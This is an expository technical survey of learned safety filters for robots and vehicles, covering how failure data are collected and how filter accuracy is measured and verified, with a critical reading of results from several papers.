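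Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the backup rollouts with ordinary filtered ones on two small systems, a cart that had to stay between two walls and a simulated car driving in a circle.

| System | Safe runs with backup rollouts | Safe runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Cart between two walls | 100% | 83.87% ± 27.92 |
| Circling car | 100% | 97.66% ± 3.41 |

Three networks were trained for each setting. The large spread for the cart is almost exactly what would result if two networks were safe in nearly every run and the third in only about 52% of runs. Training without backup rollouts therefore seems to have usually worked but occasionally failed badly. Three networks are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

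They did not repeat the test on the humanoid. They also report no run with a smaller buffer, so they support the benefit of keeping old failures with the argument about forgetting, not with a measurement.

More failures in the buffer do not always improve the filter. When the task policy trained without the filter in the loop, the share of safe runs for the cart fell to 97.52%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the buffer and made a good filter harder to learn.

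### The humanoid results

The main test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region representing the space around a person. In one task it followed walking commands, and in the other it also received a push at the start of each run. The comparison filter was a hand-designed barrier that treats the robot as a disc that has a 40-centimetre radius and can change velocity instantly. With a higher gain, this barrier lets the robot approach the region faster.

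| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

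In the walking task, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return (the total task reward) and violated the constraint in about two of 4,096 runs. The barrier with a gain of 1 had almost the same return and about 12 violations. FAITH improved on the simple barrier, but the barrier was already very good at this task.

In the pushing task, FAITH had about 596 violations and the best barrier about 634. If the runs were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Falling does not count as a failure in this task, and the robot learned to fall away from the protected region when it could not both stay upright and keep clear. This also gave FAITH a much lower return.

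The published spreads for the humanoid measure variation between runs of one controller, not between separately trained networks. Results from several trained humanoid controllers would be useful, because the cart networks varied so much without backup rollouts. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a real G1 but did not measure its failure rate there.

### Driving into trouble on purpose

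The racing simulator that Oh and colleagues used always resets the car to rest at the nearest point on a reference path along the track. A stationary car is safe regardless of the critic's estimate, so data from these reset states are nearly useless. The researchers therefore drive the car into difficult states before they start recording.

First, a racing policy drives for up to 25 seconds. In 60% of episodes, the policy is one trained to overtake, which brings the car close to opponents. This phase can end early when the car is near an opponent or brakes hard at high speed.

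A second phase then makes the situation worse. In 30% of episodes, the program keeps choosing the action the critic rates most dangerous. In another 30% it chooses at random, and in the rest it mixes the two. In 40% of episodes, it also holds the throttle fully open, to imitate a driver who has missed the braking point. Whenever the critic's value for an action falls below a threshold, the phase has a 20% chance of ending. The backup policy then has to save the car, and the program records those transitions.

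The buffer could hold 20 million transitions, and training used 12.8 million, so it never had to discard old failures. At 30 steps per second, 12.8 million steps are about five days of driving. Training took more than three weeks because the simulator runs in real time and cannot be reset directly to a useful starting state, so most of the time went into the two preparatory phases needed to reach one.

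The scheme can miss dangerous states because the critic determines when the second phase ends, even when the actions are random. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous corner as safe, recording will not start there. The car can still reach the corner while the backup policy is driving, so the error may not be permanent.

In the study with human drivers, the filter significantly reduced how often the car left the track compared with unassisted driving, but the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues point out that the opponents in training were ordinary simulated drivers rather than adversaries. The filter therefore had few examples of an opponent deliberately causing a collision. The researchers did not train a filter without the preparatory phases, so we do not know how much those phases contributed.

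Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, do much less to seek out failures. They generate random commands, pass them through the partly trained filter and store the result. An episode ends at the first violation, so the failures in the data are the filter's own mistakes. Their networks learn the value of each state and how fast each action would change that value, which lets the filter solve a quadratic program without a model of the dynamics.

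Random commands can still produce many states near the boundary. Kim and Kim draw a new average command for each episode, so in some episodes the commands keep pushing the system in the same direction. If they push the cart toward a wall, the filter lets the value fall only gradually, and the cart spends much of the episode near the filter's estimated boundary. The commands also sometimes brake harder than the filter requires, which can reveal an overly cautious boundary.

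The method learned a value function close to the exact one for a cart between two walls. It also reduced failures during reinforcement learning on a double pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. Random commands easily reach the boundary in these small systems. A humanoid given random joint commands would mostly fall over, so the data would contain many failures but few examples of walking close to a person.

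### Carrying failures further back

A recorded failure teaches more if training can quickly connect it to the actions that caused it. The standard update carries it back by one step at a time, whereas *λ-Reachability* uses the recorded margins over many steps:

y = min{ ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₙ₋₁), b }

The program draws the number of steps n at random. The last term, b, is usually the critic's value at xₙ, but the program sometimes omits b, more often when n is large. These omissions make repeated updates converge without the usual discounting. With the paper's main setting, λ = 0.99, and a limit of 200 steps, about 70% of targets for a state 30 steps before a failure include the failure. With the one-step update, information about the failure reaches that state only through 30 successive estimates.

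The training data came from simulated humanoids, with 37 joints for the simulation tests and 29 for the tests on the real robot. A random event disturbed the robot at the start of each episode, and in one task the program also threw balls at it. The table gives the share of states that the critic classified as safe but that were followed by a failure.

| Test | One-step update | Many-step update | Trained on known outcomes |
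|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.31% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.68% | 6.49% | 2.71% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 60.47% | 6.12% | 2.05% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.21% | 20.31% | 19.92% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.20% | 30.54% | 23.21% |

All three methods learned from the same kind of recordings, so the way a method reuses failures can matter as much as their number. But the simulation test put the one-step update at a disadvantage because it lasted only 2,000 training steps, and the slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the targets needs about 200 steps to catch up. Information about a failure could therefore spread back only about ten time steps. Longer training would probably narrow the gap.

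In the real-robot tests, the many-step method also had loss terms that the one-step baseline lacked. Setting λ = 0 reduces the many-step target to a single step, but the method still misclassified a smaller share of unsafe states than the baseline in the pushing test (31.80% compared with 45.21%). Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than longer targets.

The critics do worse on the real robot because its sensor readings differ from the simulated ones. In the pushing test, looking about two steps ahead worked slightly better than looking about 100 steps ahead. *λ-Reachability* attributes this to sensor noise, which makes the distant future harder to predict.

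Many-step targets describe what happens under the policy that made the recording, so old data can be misleading once the policy changes. A cart that crashed because it coasted might have stopped with full braking, but the recorded margins cannot show this. The method therefore scores a fixed policy and does not choose safer actions. Its critics also start with high safety ratings for every state, and training lowers the ratings only where the data contain danger, so a filter that used such a critic would tend to let actions through in regions without data.

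### Making failures more frequent

Engineers who test automated vehicles have long faced a similar shortage of failures. Suppose a driver should start braking but has a 10% chance of failing to do so in each tenth of a second, and the car crashes after six failures in a row. The probability of a crash is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, so 6,400 simulated runs will almost certainly contain no crashes. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the change.

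Now raise the chance of a lapse to 50%. The crash probability becomes 0.5⁶, or one in 64, and 6,400 runs contain about 100 crashes. Each crash is now more likely than it should be by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625, so it counts as only 1/15,625 of a crash. The estimate is

100/6,400 × 1/15,625 = 10⁻⁶

which is correct. Getting 100 crashes from the original driver would take about 100 million runs.

The correction is essential for estimating a crash rate but usually unhelpful for training a filter, because whether the cart can still stop does not depend on how often it gets into that position. If the loss included the weights, each crash would again have almost no influence on average. The disturbances at the start of the *λ-Reachability* episodes and the preparatory phases in the racing simulator both make dangerous states more frequent without reweighting them.

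Leaving out the weights can bias the critic if the change affects the system's response to an action. Suppose the program makes strong gusts of wind more common throughout an episode, and the critic learns the average outcome. Its estimates will then reflect more wind than there really is and be too cautious. A critic that learns the worst outcome would not have this problem, as long as the strongest gusts stay the same.

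Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced for vehicle testing in 2023, removes the uneventful steps from the record and connects each critical state directly to the next. If a crash comes 300 steps after a bad decision but only five of those steps are critical, information about the crash has to pass back through five steps instead of 300. Many-step targets also shorten this path, without requiring anyone to identify the critical steps, which is difficult while the safety boundary is still unknown.

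### Unsafe states that experts avoid

Deliberately causing failures on a real machine can be too dangerous or expensive. A designer may have only recordings of an expert who never failed, and must then infer the unsafe states from what the expert avoided.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe several ways to get examples of unsafe states from expert demonstrations. One method samples states just outside the region the expert visited and labels them unsafe, which is inefficient in high dimensions. A later version needs fewer samples because it labels the outermost states the expert visited as unsafe instead. Another method simulates actions the expert would be unlikely to take and labels the resulting states unsafe.

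All of these methods treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. Suppose the expert always brakes the cart at half strength and so keeps it at least v² metres from the wall. At 1 m/s, the cart never gets closer than one metre, although it could stop in half a metre at full strength. The first two methods would therefore put the boundary about twice as far from the wall as necessary. The third could label a state unsafe because the cart had braked unusually hard to reach it.

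Yang and Sibai use a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. If this controller would enter a region that the expert avoids, the region is probably unsafe. In each round, their algorithm runs the reference controller with a safety filter based on the current classifier, then trains the classifier to distinguish the states visited from the expert's states. The updated classifier improves the filter for the next round, and the remaining differences from the expert refine the classifier further. Yang and Sibai then train the barrier function on simulated trajectories labeled by the final classifier.

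An expert avoids both crashes and the states from which a crash is inevitable. Yang and Sibai cite a proof that, under ideal conditions, comparing the expert with a reference controller in this way recovers the whole backward reachable tube. The labels would then cover states that inevitably lead to a crash, without anyone solving the reachability problem. But the expert has to come as close to danger as the task makes worthwhile. With the half-braking expert, the classifier would still label many recoverable states unsafe. If neither the expert nor the reference controller goes near some hazard, the comparison provides no evidence about it.

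Yang and Sibai tested the method on four small simulated systems, the most complex being a quadrotor that had to avoid the ground. The method did better than two of the earlier methods and about as well as a barrier function trained with correct labels, so the source of the unsafe examples mattered even though all the demonstrations were safe. But the conditions were favourable, because the expert was the same reference controller with a hand-designed filter. A human expert might keep away from a wall out of habit, and the method would treat that as a safety constraint. The method also needs the system's dynamics, for both the simulations and the barrier condition.

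### Failing in a learned model

If no simulator exists, a program can learn one from recorded transitions and let the filter fail in it. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) do this with Dyna-SAuR, described in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They train seven networks to predict the next state and judge where the model is reliable from the uncertainty of the combined prediction, which rises when the networks disagree.

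The filter trains entirely inside this model. At each state, it outputs a plane that divides the space of possible actions, allows the actions on one side and replaces any other action with the nearest allowed one. It earns one point for every simulated step on which the system stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low. If either condition fails, the run ends with a penalty of 100 points, so the filter learns to treat unfamiliar states as failures.

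A control policy then explores the real environment with the filter in place. The new data make the model reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can be less restrictive. Each round uses 40,000 real steps and retrains the filter from scratch.

To get more informative failures, the program restarts some simulations from states shortly before earlier failures, looking for states from which the system can still recover. For a cart balancing a pole, 30% of training runs begin 10 to 50 steps before a failure, and for a simulated two-legged walker, 45% begin 20 to 100 steps before one.

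The right interval depends on the system and its speed. In the simple cart-and-wall example, with steps of 0.02 seconds, a coasting cart passes the last point at which it can stop |v|/2 seconds before it hits the wall. At 1 m/s that is 25 steps, so the cart can still stop if it is restarted 25 to 50 steps before the crash, but not later. At 2 m/s it is 50 steps, so practically every restart in the interval is too late. Eisele and colleagues describe the interval as a heuristic, since the exact time is infeasible to compute for most systems.

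Dyna-SAuR had at most one real failure per training run on the cart-pole. On both systems, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the other methods. When Eisele and colleagues removed the special starting states, failures increased on both systems. They removed the restarts near failures and the restarts from successful runs together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Changing how the filter represents its dividing plane worsened the results more than changing the starting states.

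The low failure counts also depend on data collected beforehand. The cart-pole needed 30,000 initial steps and the walker 4 million, from controllers that already kept the system roughly stable. Eisele and colleagues added noise to the controllers' actions and replaced every second one with a random action. The comparison is fair in that it gave the other methods the same number of steps before counting failures, but it leaves out any failures during the initial collection, which could be the most damaging ones on a real robot.

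Treating uncertainty as failure makes the filter cautious by default outside the data, unlike a critic that initially rates every state as safe. This works only if the model's estimated uncertainty is high where its predictions are unreliable. Seven networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, for example if the data include no cases of the walker stepping on ice. The filter would then train on simulated recoveries that are impossible in reality.

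This caution also makes it harder to gather new data. On the cart-pole, the region where the model was certain grew far beyond the initial data and eventually included the goal. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the region grew less and performance soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider this slow expansion in high dimensions a limitation of their method.

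## How to tell whether better data made a safer filter

Better training data should produce a filter that allows fewer failures without restricting the controller more than necessary. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a filter can do better than others on one measure but worse on another.

### What the measures leave out

The failure rate is the share of runs in which the system violates the constraint. It comes closest to what an engineer wants to know, but it depends on where the runs start, how long they last and how aggressively the controller drives the system toward unsafe states. It also doesn't measure whether the system can still do its task, so a filter that never lets the cart move can have a failure rate of zero.

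IoU and the false-safe share measure the accuracy of the learned boundary instead. Suppose two filters for the cart cover positions from 0 to 2 metres and velocities from −2 to 2 m/s. One uses p − 0.4v², which underestimates the braking distance, and the other uses p − 0.6v², which overestimates it. Their IoU scores are almost equal, at 0.962 and 0.965, but 3.8% of the states that the first filter labels safe are doomed, compared with none for the second. The false-safe share shows this difference, but a filter can also get a share of zero by labelling hardly any states safe.

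A high IoU is easy to reach when most states are safe. In Park and Tu's tests on the 13-variable quadrotor, the controller from MPC-guided DeepReach stayed safe from 94.6% of starting states. With this controller, a network that classified every state as safe would score 0.946, which is higher than the network trained on uniform points (0.910) and almost as high as Steer2Reach (0.954).

These scores also depend on each method's own controller, because the reference set contains the states from which that controller stays safe. Suppose a filter's emergency action brakes the cart at only half strength, and its boundary encloses exactly the states that half braking keeps safe. The filter's IoU is 1 and its false-safe share is zero, although it excludes 12% of the recoverable states. Park and Tu therefore also report the share of states each controller keeps safe, which on the F1Tenth car was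 82% for MPC-guided DeepReach and 72% for Steer2Reach.

In their tests, each network also controls the opponent when the system has one. In the pursuit game, the network trained with residual-based sampling kept the largest share of states safe, 92.3%, but had the lowest IoU. That share may be high because its evader was better than the others or because its pursuer was worse.

Recovered volume is the share of the state space still classed as safe after the statistical correction, and it reflects both safety and permissiveness. But if a small region of states from which failure is unavoidable has high learned values, the threshold for calling a state safe can rise so high that few or no states meet it.

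### Verification by random testing

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe the kind of test behind most recovered volumes. The program takes all states whose learned value exceeds a threshold as the candidate safe set. It draws N states from this set independently, simulates the learned controller from each one, and counts the failures, k. It then looks for an unsafe share ε that satisfies

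Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ η

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in N tests if a share ε of the set were unsafe. If this probability is at most η, the program reports that the unsafe share is at most ε, with at most an η chance that an unlucky sample makes this wrong. The test counts states from which the learned controller fails, which may include states that a better controller could keep safe. The bound therefore also holds for the share of states from which no controller could stay safe.

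Without any failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ η. To claim that at most 0.1% of states are unsafe, with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the program needs

N ≥ ln(10⁻¹⁶) / ln(0.999) ≈ 36,823

tests. The extreme confidence is cheap, since an error probability of 1% would still take 4,603 tests. It is also useful, because a program usually tries many thresholds and each one adds a chance of error. After a thousand thresholds, the probability that any of the claims is wrong is still at most 10⁻¹³.

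The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so a 40-variable system needs no more tests than the cart. This is a large advantage over complete verification. However, random testing bounds how common the unsafe states are but does not show where they are.

An earlier version of the method accepted only sets in which no test had failed. Lin and Bansal show how much this rule can shrink the recovered volume, using a DeepReach network for three vehicles that must avoid one another. The largest set without a failure covered 0.56 of the state space and was certified 99.999% safe. Accepting some failures increased the volume to 0.81, while the certified level fell only to 99.974%. Because both results came from the same network, recovered volumes are comparable between papers only when they use the same ε and η. Feng, Qiu and Bansal use ε = 0.1% and η = 10⁻¹⁶.

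Lin and Bansal derive the same bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to measure how large a predictor's errors usually are. In their derivation, the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution with mean (N − k)/(N + 1). In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 tests failed, which implies with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. They also prove that split conformal prediction, the common form of the method, is in general a special case of the sampling argument above. Verification described as "scenario-based" in one paper and "conformal" in another may therefore provide the same guarantee.

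Recovered volume can rise even when the controller does not improve. Lin and Bansal retrained the network to predict the outcomes of simulated runs under the existing controller, giving overcautious errors a thousandth of the weight of optimistic ones. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, the recovered volume rose from zero to 0.19 with at most 0.01% unsafe states. The original controller could already land safely from many states, but the original network could not reliably identify them. If recovered volume rises after a change in training data, the cause could also be either a better controller or better predictions about the same one.

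All these results assume that the simulation matches the real system. If simulated wind were weaker than real wind, for example, a filter would pass the tests too easily. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Where the system spends its time

The certificate applies only to states drawn in the same way as the test states, and a system in operation does not visit states uniformly. Suppose a narrow band along the boundary holds 0.5% of the candidate safe set's volume, and the filter wrongly classifies 10% of the states in this band as safe but makes no mistakes elsewhere. The overall error is then 0.05%. Of a million test states drawn uniformly from the set, about 500 would fail, and the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.07% on the unsafe share, so the filter would pass a test that allows 0.1%.

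If the system spends 20% of its time in the band and visits all parts of it equally, the filter misjudges 2% of the states the system visits, which is 40 times the error rate in the test. The system is likely to spend so much time in the band whenever a controller keeps pushing toward the constraint, as a racing driver does, because the filter then repeatedly stops the system near the boundary.

The discrepancy can be much larger in high dimensions. A system that uses only half the range of each of ten variables occupies 1/1,024 of the volume, or just under 0.1%. Even with a certificate that at most 0.1% of states are unsafe, every state the system visits could be unsafe. The number of tests does not grow with dimension, but the same certificate can guarantee much less about the system in use.

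Testing therefore has the same problem as training, which is that states in the band are rare. Of 36,823 uniform tests, only about 184 would land there. However, Lin and Bansal's theorem holds for any distribution of test states, so engineers can test the band separately. They can draw states uniformly, keep those whose learned value is only slightly above the threshold, and run all 36,823 tests on them. This takes about 200 draws for every state kept, but evaluating a network usually takes much less computation than simulating a trajectory. The separate test would still miss doomed states to which the network assigns high values.

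Another option is to test the complete system as people will use it. Successive states in a run are not independent, so each run counts as only one test. At 25 seconds each, 36,823 runs would take almost 11 days of continuous driving. If a 5% error probability is acceptable, 2,995 runs without a failure are enough to conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.1% per run.

Published tests of this kind are much smaller. Feng, Qiu and Bansal's racing filter had 30 crash-free runs. With the error probability of 10⁻¹⁶ that they require for recovered volume, those runs would show only that the failure rate is below 71%. A result from complete runs also applies only to the controller and conditions tested, because a more aggressive driver would reach different states.

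### Good by volume, wrong at the boundary

Lee and colleagues argue that volume-based scores can hide serious errors in the shape of the boundary, so they also evaluate the boundary directly. They take 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space and compare the predicted boundary on each slice with a reference.

The first measure is based on the distance from each point on the predicted or true boundary to the nearest point on the other. The 95th percentile of these distances is calculated for each slice, then averaged over the ten worst slices. The second measure is the share of slices where the predicted boundary has the wrong number of separate curves, and the third is the share where the network predicts no boundary at all.

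The results below are for the 40-variable publisher-subscriber system. Each method uses the learning rate that gave it the highest IoU. The task is to reach a target, so a false-safe state here is one from which the network wrongly predicts that the system will reach the target.

| Measure | MPC-guided DeepReach | Steer2Reach | Contract2Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.963 |
| False-safe states | 0.25% | 2.53% | 3.04% |
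| Boundary distance, ten worst slices | 0.424 | 0.553 | 0.350 |
| Slices with the wrong number of curves | 72% | 62% | 27% |
| Slices with no predicted boundary | 9% | 0% | 0% |

One can argue from these figures that MPC-guided DeepReach is the better filter. When it calls a randomly chosen state safe, it is 12 times less likely to be wrong. The slices also contain only states in which one group of subscribers shares one value and the rest share another, which almost never happens in a random state. And the number of curves is a crude measure, because a tiny false island counts as much as a large missing piece, and a missing piece may only make the filter too cautious.

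The argument for Contract2Reach is that a filter makes its difficult decisions at the boundary, where the slope of the value function determines the emergency action. In use, the publisher pushes all the subscribers in the same direction and the damping shrinks the differences between them, so states with similar subscribers may be more common than under uniform sampling. On one slice where 12 subscribers vary together, MPC-guided DeepReach found only two of the reference boundary's four curves at every learning rate. Contract2Reach mostly erred on the cautious side, by missing narrow strips of states from which the system can reach the target.

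The better filter depends on the states in which it will be used, and neither set of scores measures that. The evidence favours MPC-guided DeepReach for uniformly distributed states and Contract2Reach for states like those on the slices. Even on the slices, though, Contract2Reach is not very accurate. Its boundary has the wrong number of pieces on 27% of them, and a distance of 0.35 is large when each variable ranges only from −1 to 1.

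The comparison also depends on the learning rate. Averaged over five learning rates, the share of slices with the wrong number of curves was 52% for MPC-guided DeepReach and 37% for Contract2Reach, a much smaller gap than the 72% and 27% found at the learning rates chosen by IoU. Contract2Reach's average false-safe share was 1.46%, half its figure in the table. Choosing the learning rate by IoU therefore made MPC-guided DeepReach look worse on the number of curves and Contract2Reach look worse on false-safe share, where each was already the weaker method.

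Boundary scores require a reference solution. Lee and colleagues had none for the quadrotor, so they could not score its boundary. Systems complicated enough to need a learned filter will usually lack a reference solution too.

### When two papers disagree

Two papers rank Steer2Reach and MPC-guided DeepReach differently on the 40-variable system. MPC-guided DeepReach had an IoU of 0.983 in both, but Steer2Reach scored 0.988 in Park and Tu's tests and 0.968 in Lee and colleagues'. Random initialization is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard deviation over Park and Tu's three runs was only 0.0004. The papers print different target sets for this system, so the two groups may not have solved exactly the same problem.

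Tuning can easily produce differences of this size. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates for every method. Plain DeepReach reached an IoU of 0.927 at the best one, but its average was 0.523 with a standard deviation of 0.479, so it must have failed almost completely at some of the others. Park and Tu ran MPC-guided DeepReach with its published default settings, so it may have performed far below its best. Researchers also usually know their own method better than a rival's.

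Giving different methods equal amounts of data is also hard. Park and Tu matched the number of collocation points, but MPC-guided DeepReach also received labels. Contract2Reach's settings for the 40-variable system imply about 200 billion sample evaluations, since it trains each of 50 time slices for 30,000 steps with 131,072 samples per step. That is roughly 20 times as many as in Feng, Qiu and Bansal's published settings for MPC-guided DeepReach. The ratio overstates the difference in computation, because Contract2Reach reuses stored samples and does not have to differentiate through the network's slope. Which method performs better can depend on whether the comparison matches the number of points, training steps or computing time.

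Three or four runs are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. On the F1Tenth car, Steer2Reach beat uniform sampling by 0.035 in IoU, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.044, so these runs do not show that steering helped. On the vertical drone, uniform sampling averaged 0.827 with a standard deviation of 0.279, which is what two runs at 0.99 and one at 0.50 would give. If one of the three runs did fail, the true failure probability could be from about 1% to 91%.

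With so few runs, the choice of significance test can also change whether a result counts as significant. Dallas and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only whether boundary trajectories did better. With their four runs in each group, a difference must reach 1.94 standard errors to be significant in a one-sided test and 2.45 in a two-sided test. Their narrowest significant result, an IoU of 0.75 against 0.72, is a difference of about 1.97 standard errors, so it would not be significant in a two-sided test.

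IoU scores from different papers may measure agreement with different kinds of reference. Dallas and colleagues compare each racing network with a network of the same kind from a larger training run. Teoh and colleagues use a grid solution for their six-variable game, and Park and Tu use the outcomes of each network's own controller. A score of 0.75 in one paper and 0.96 in another therefore does not show which filter is better.

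The name of a measure can be misleading. Park and Tu report "precision", which normally means the share of states called safe that really are safe, so one minus precision is the false-safe share. But the formula they print divides the correctly identified safe states by all states that are actually safe, which gives recall. Recall doesn't measure how many unsafe states are called safe.

Their numbers do not make clear whether they calculated precision or recall. For MPC-guided DeepReach on the 40-variable system, reading the figure as precision gives a false-safe share of 0.29%, close to Lee and colleagues' 0.25%. On the quadrotor, reading it as precision gives 1.04%, but reading it as recall and combining it with the IoU gives 0.12%, close to Lee and colleagues' 0.14%. Their IoU scores are therefore safer to rely on.

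### Correcting the filter while it runs

Testing a filter before deployment can miss states that matter during use, so a filter can also monitor its own errors as it runs and become more cautious when they grow. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use this method, which they call adaptive conformal filtering, for a filter that switches between a task policy and a learned backup policy.

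Before each action, the safety critic estimates its value, Q(x, u). One step later, the system has reached the next state, and the program can compute the usual training target y from the critic's value there. If Q was higher than y, the critic was too optimistic by Q − y. The program stores these errors and calculates an allowance q that is large enough to cover most of them. It lets the next task action through only if

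Q(x, u) − q ≥ βc + (1 − β) ℓ(x)

where c is the required safety value and β is the discount factor. If the allowance covers the critic's error on this step, the condition ensures that the next state has a learned value of at least c. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

The program also adjusts how many past errors the allowance has to cover. It starts with a tolerated error share α and updates it after every step:

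α_new = α_old + 0.05 × (0.2 − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. The values 0.05 and 0.2 come from the tests on a simulated car. When e is 0, α rises by 0.01 and the allowance shrinks; when e is 1, α falls by 0.04 and the allowance grows. These changes balance when errors exceed the allowance on 20% of steps. If α falls too low, the allowance becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

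This rule keeps the long-run share of such errors close to the 20% target, even if conditions change and successive states depend on one another. If α starts at 0.2, the share is within 1.7 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but the bound is 17 points after 100 steps, so the guarantee is weak early in a run.

The guarantee concerns whether the critic's estimate at one step agrees with its estimate at the next, not whether the system is truly safe. Suppose the critic assigns +0.1 to every state on the path of a cart that can no longer stop. Each estimate agrees with the next, so the program detects no error until the cart is about 0.1 metres from the wall. The method can detect predictions that keep turning out too high, but it can miss wrong estimates that stay consistent from step to step. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and state that it does not certify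 the backup policy.

The long-run average can also meet its target even if errors cluster at the worst moments. A 20% target allows about 200 errors in 1,000 steps, and a single error near the boundary may be enough to cause a crash. Steps with an infinite allowance count as error-free, although the filter makes no real prediction on them. Huriot and colleagues conclude that at least 80% of the steps under the task policy satisfy the safety condition in the long run, but their proof covers the average over all steps. If the backup policy controls 424 of 1,000 steps, as it did in one of their tests, all 200 errors could fall in the remaining 576, an error rate of about 35%.

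They tested the method on two simulated cars that navigate from images. In the harder environment, the car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, and the critic had learned from trajectories of a different policy. With a fixed threshold, the learned value was below zero on 140 of 1,000 steps on average. Adaptive filtering with a 20% target reduced this to 36. The backup policy controlled the car for about the same number of steps with both filters (435 and 424), so using it more often cannot alone explain the improvement. The car reached 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

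In the simpler environment, random changes to the speed and steering made the car behave differently than in training. Adaptive filtering reduced the number of steps with a low learned value from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps. Both experiments scored safety with the same learned value that the filter uses, so they do not show how often the cars hit an obstacle.
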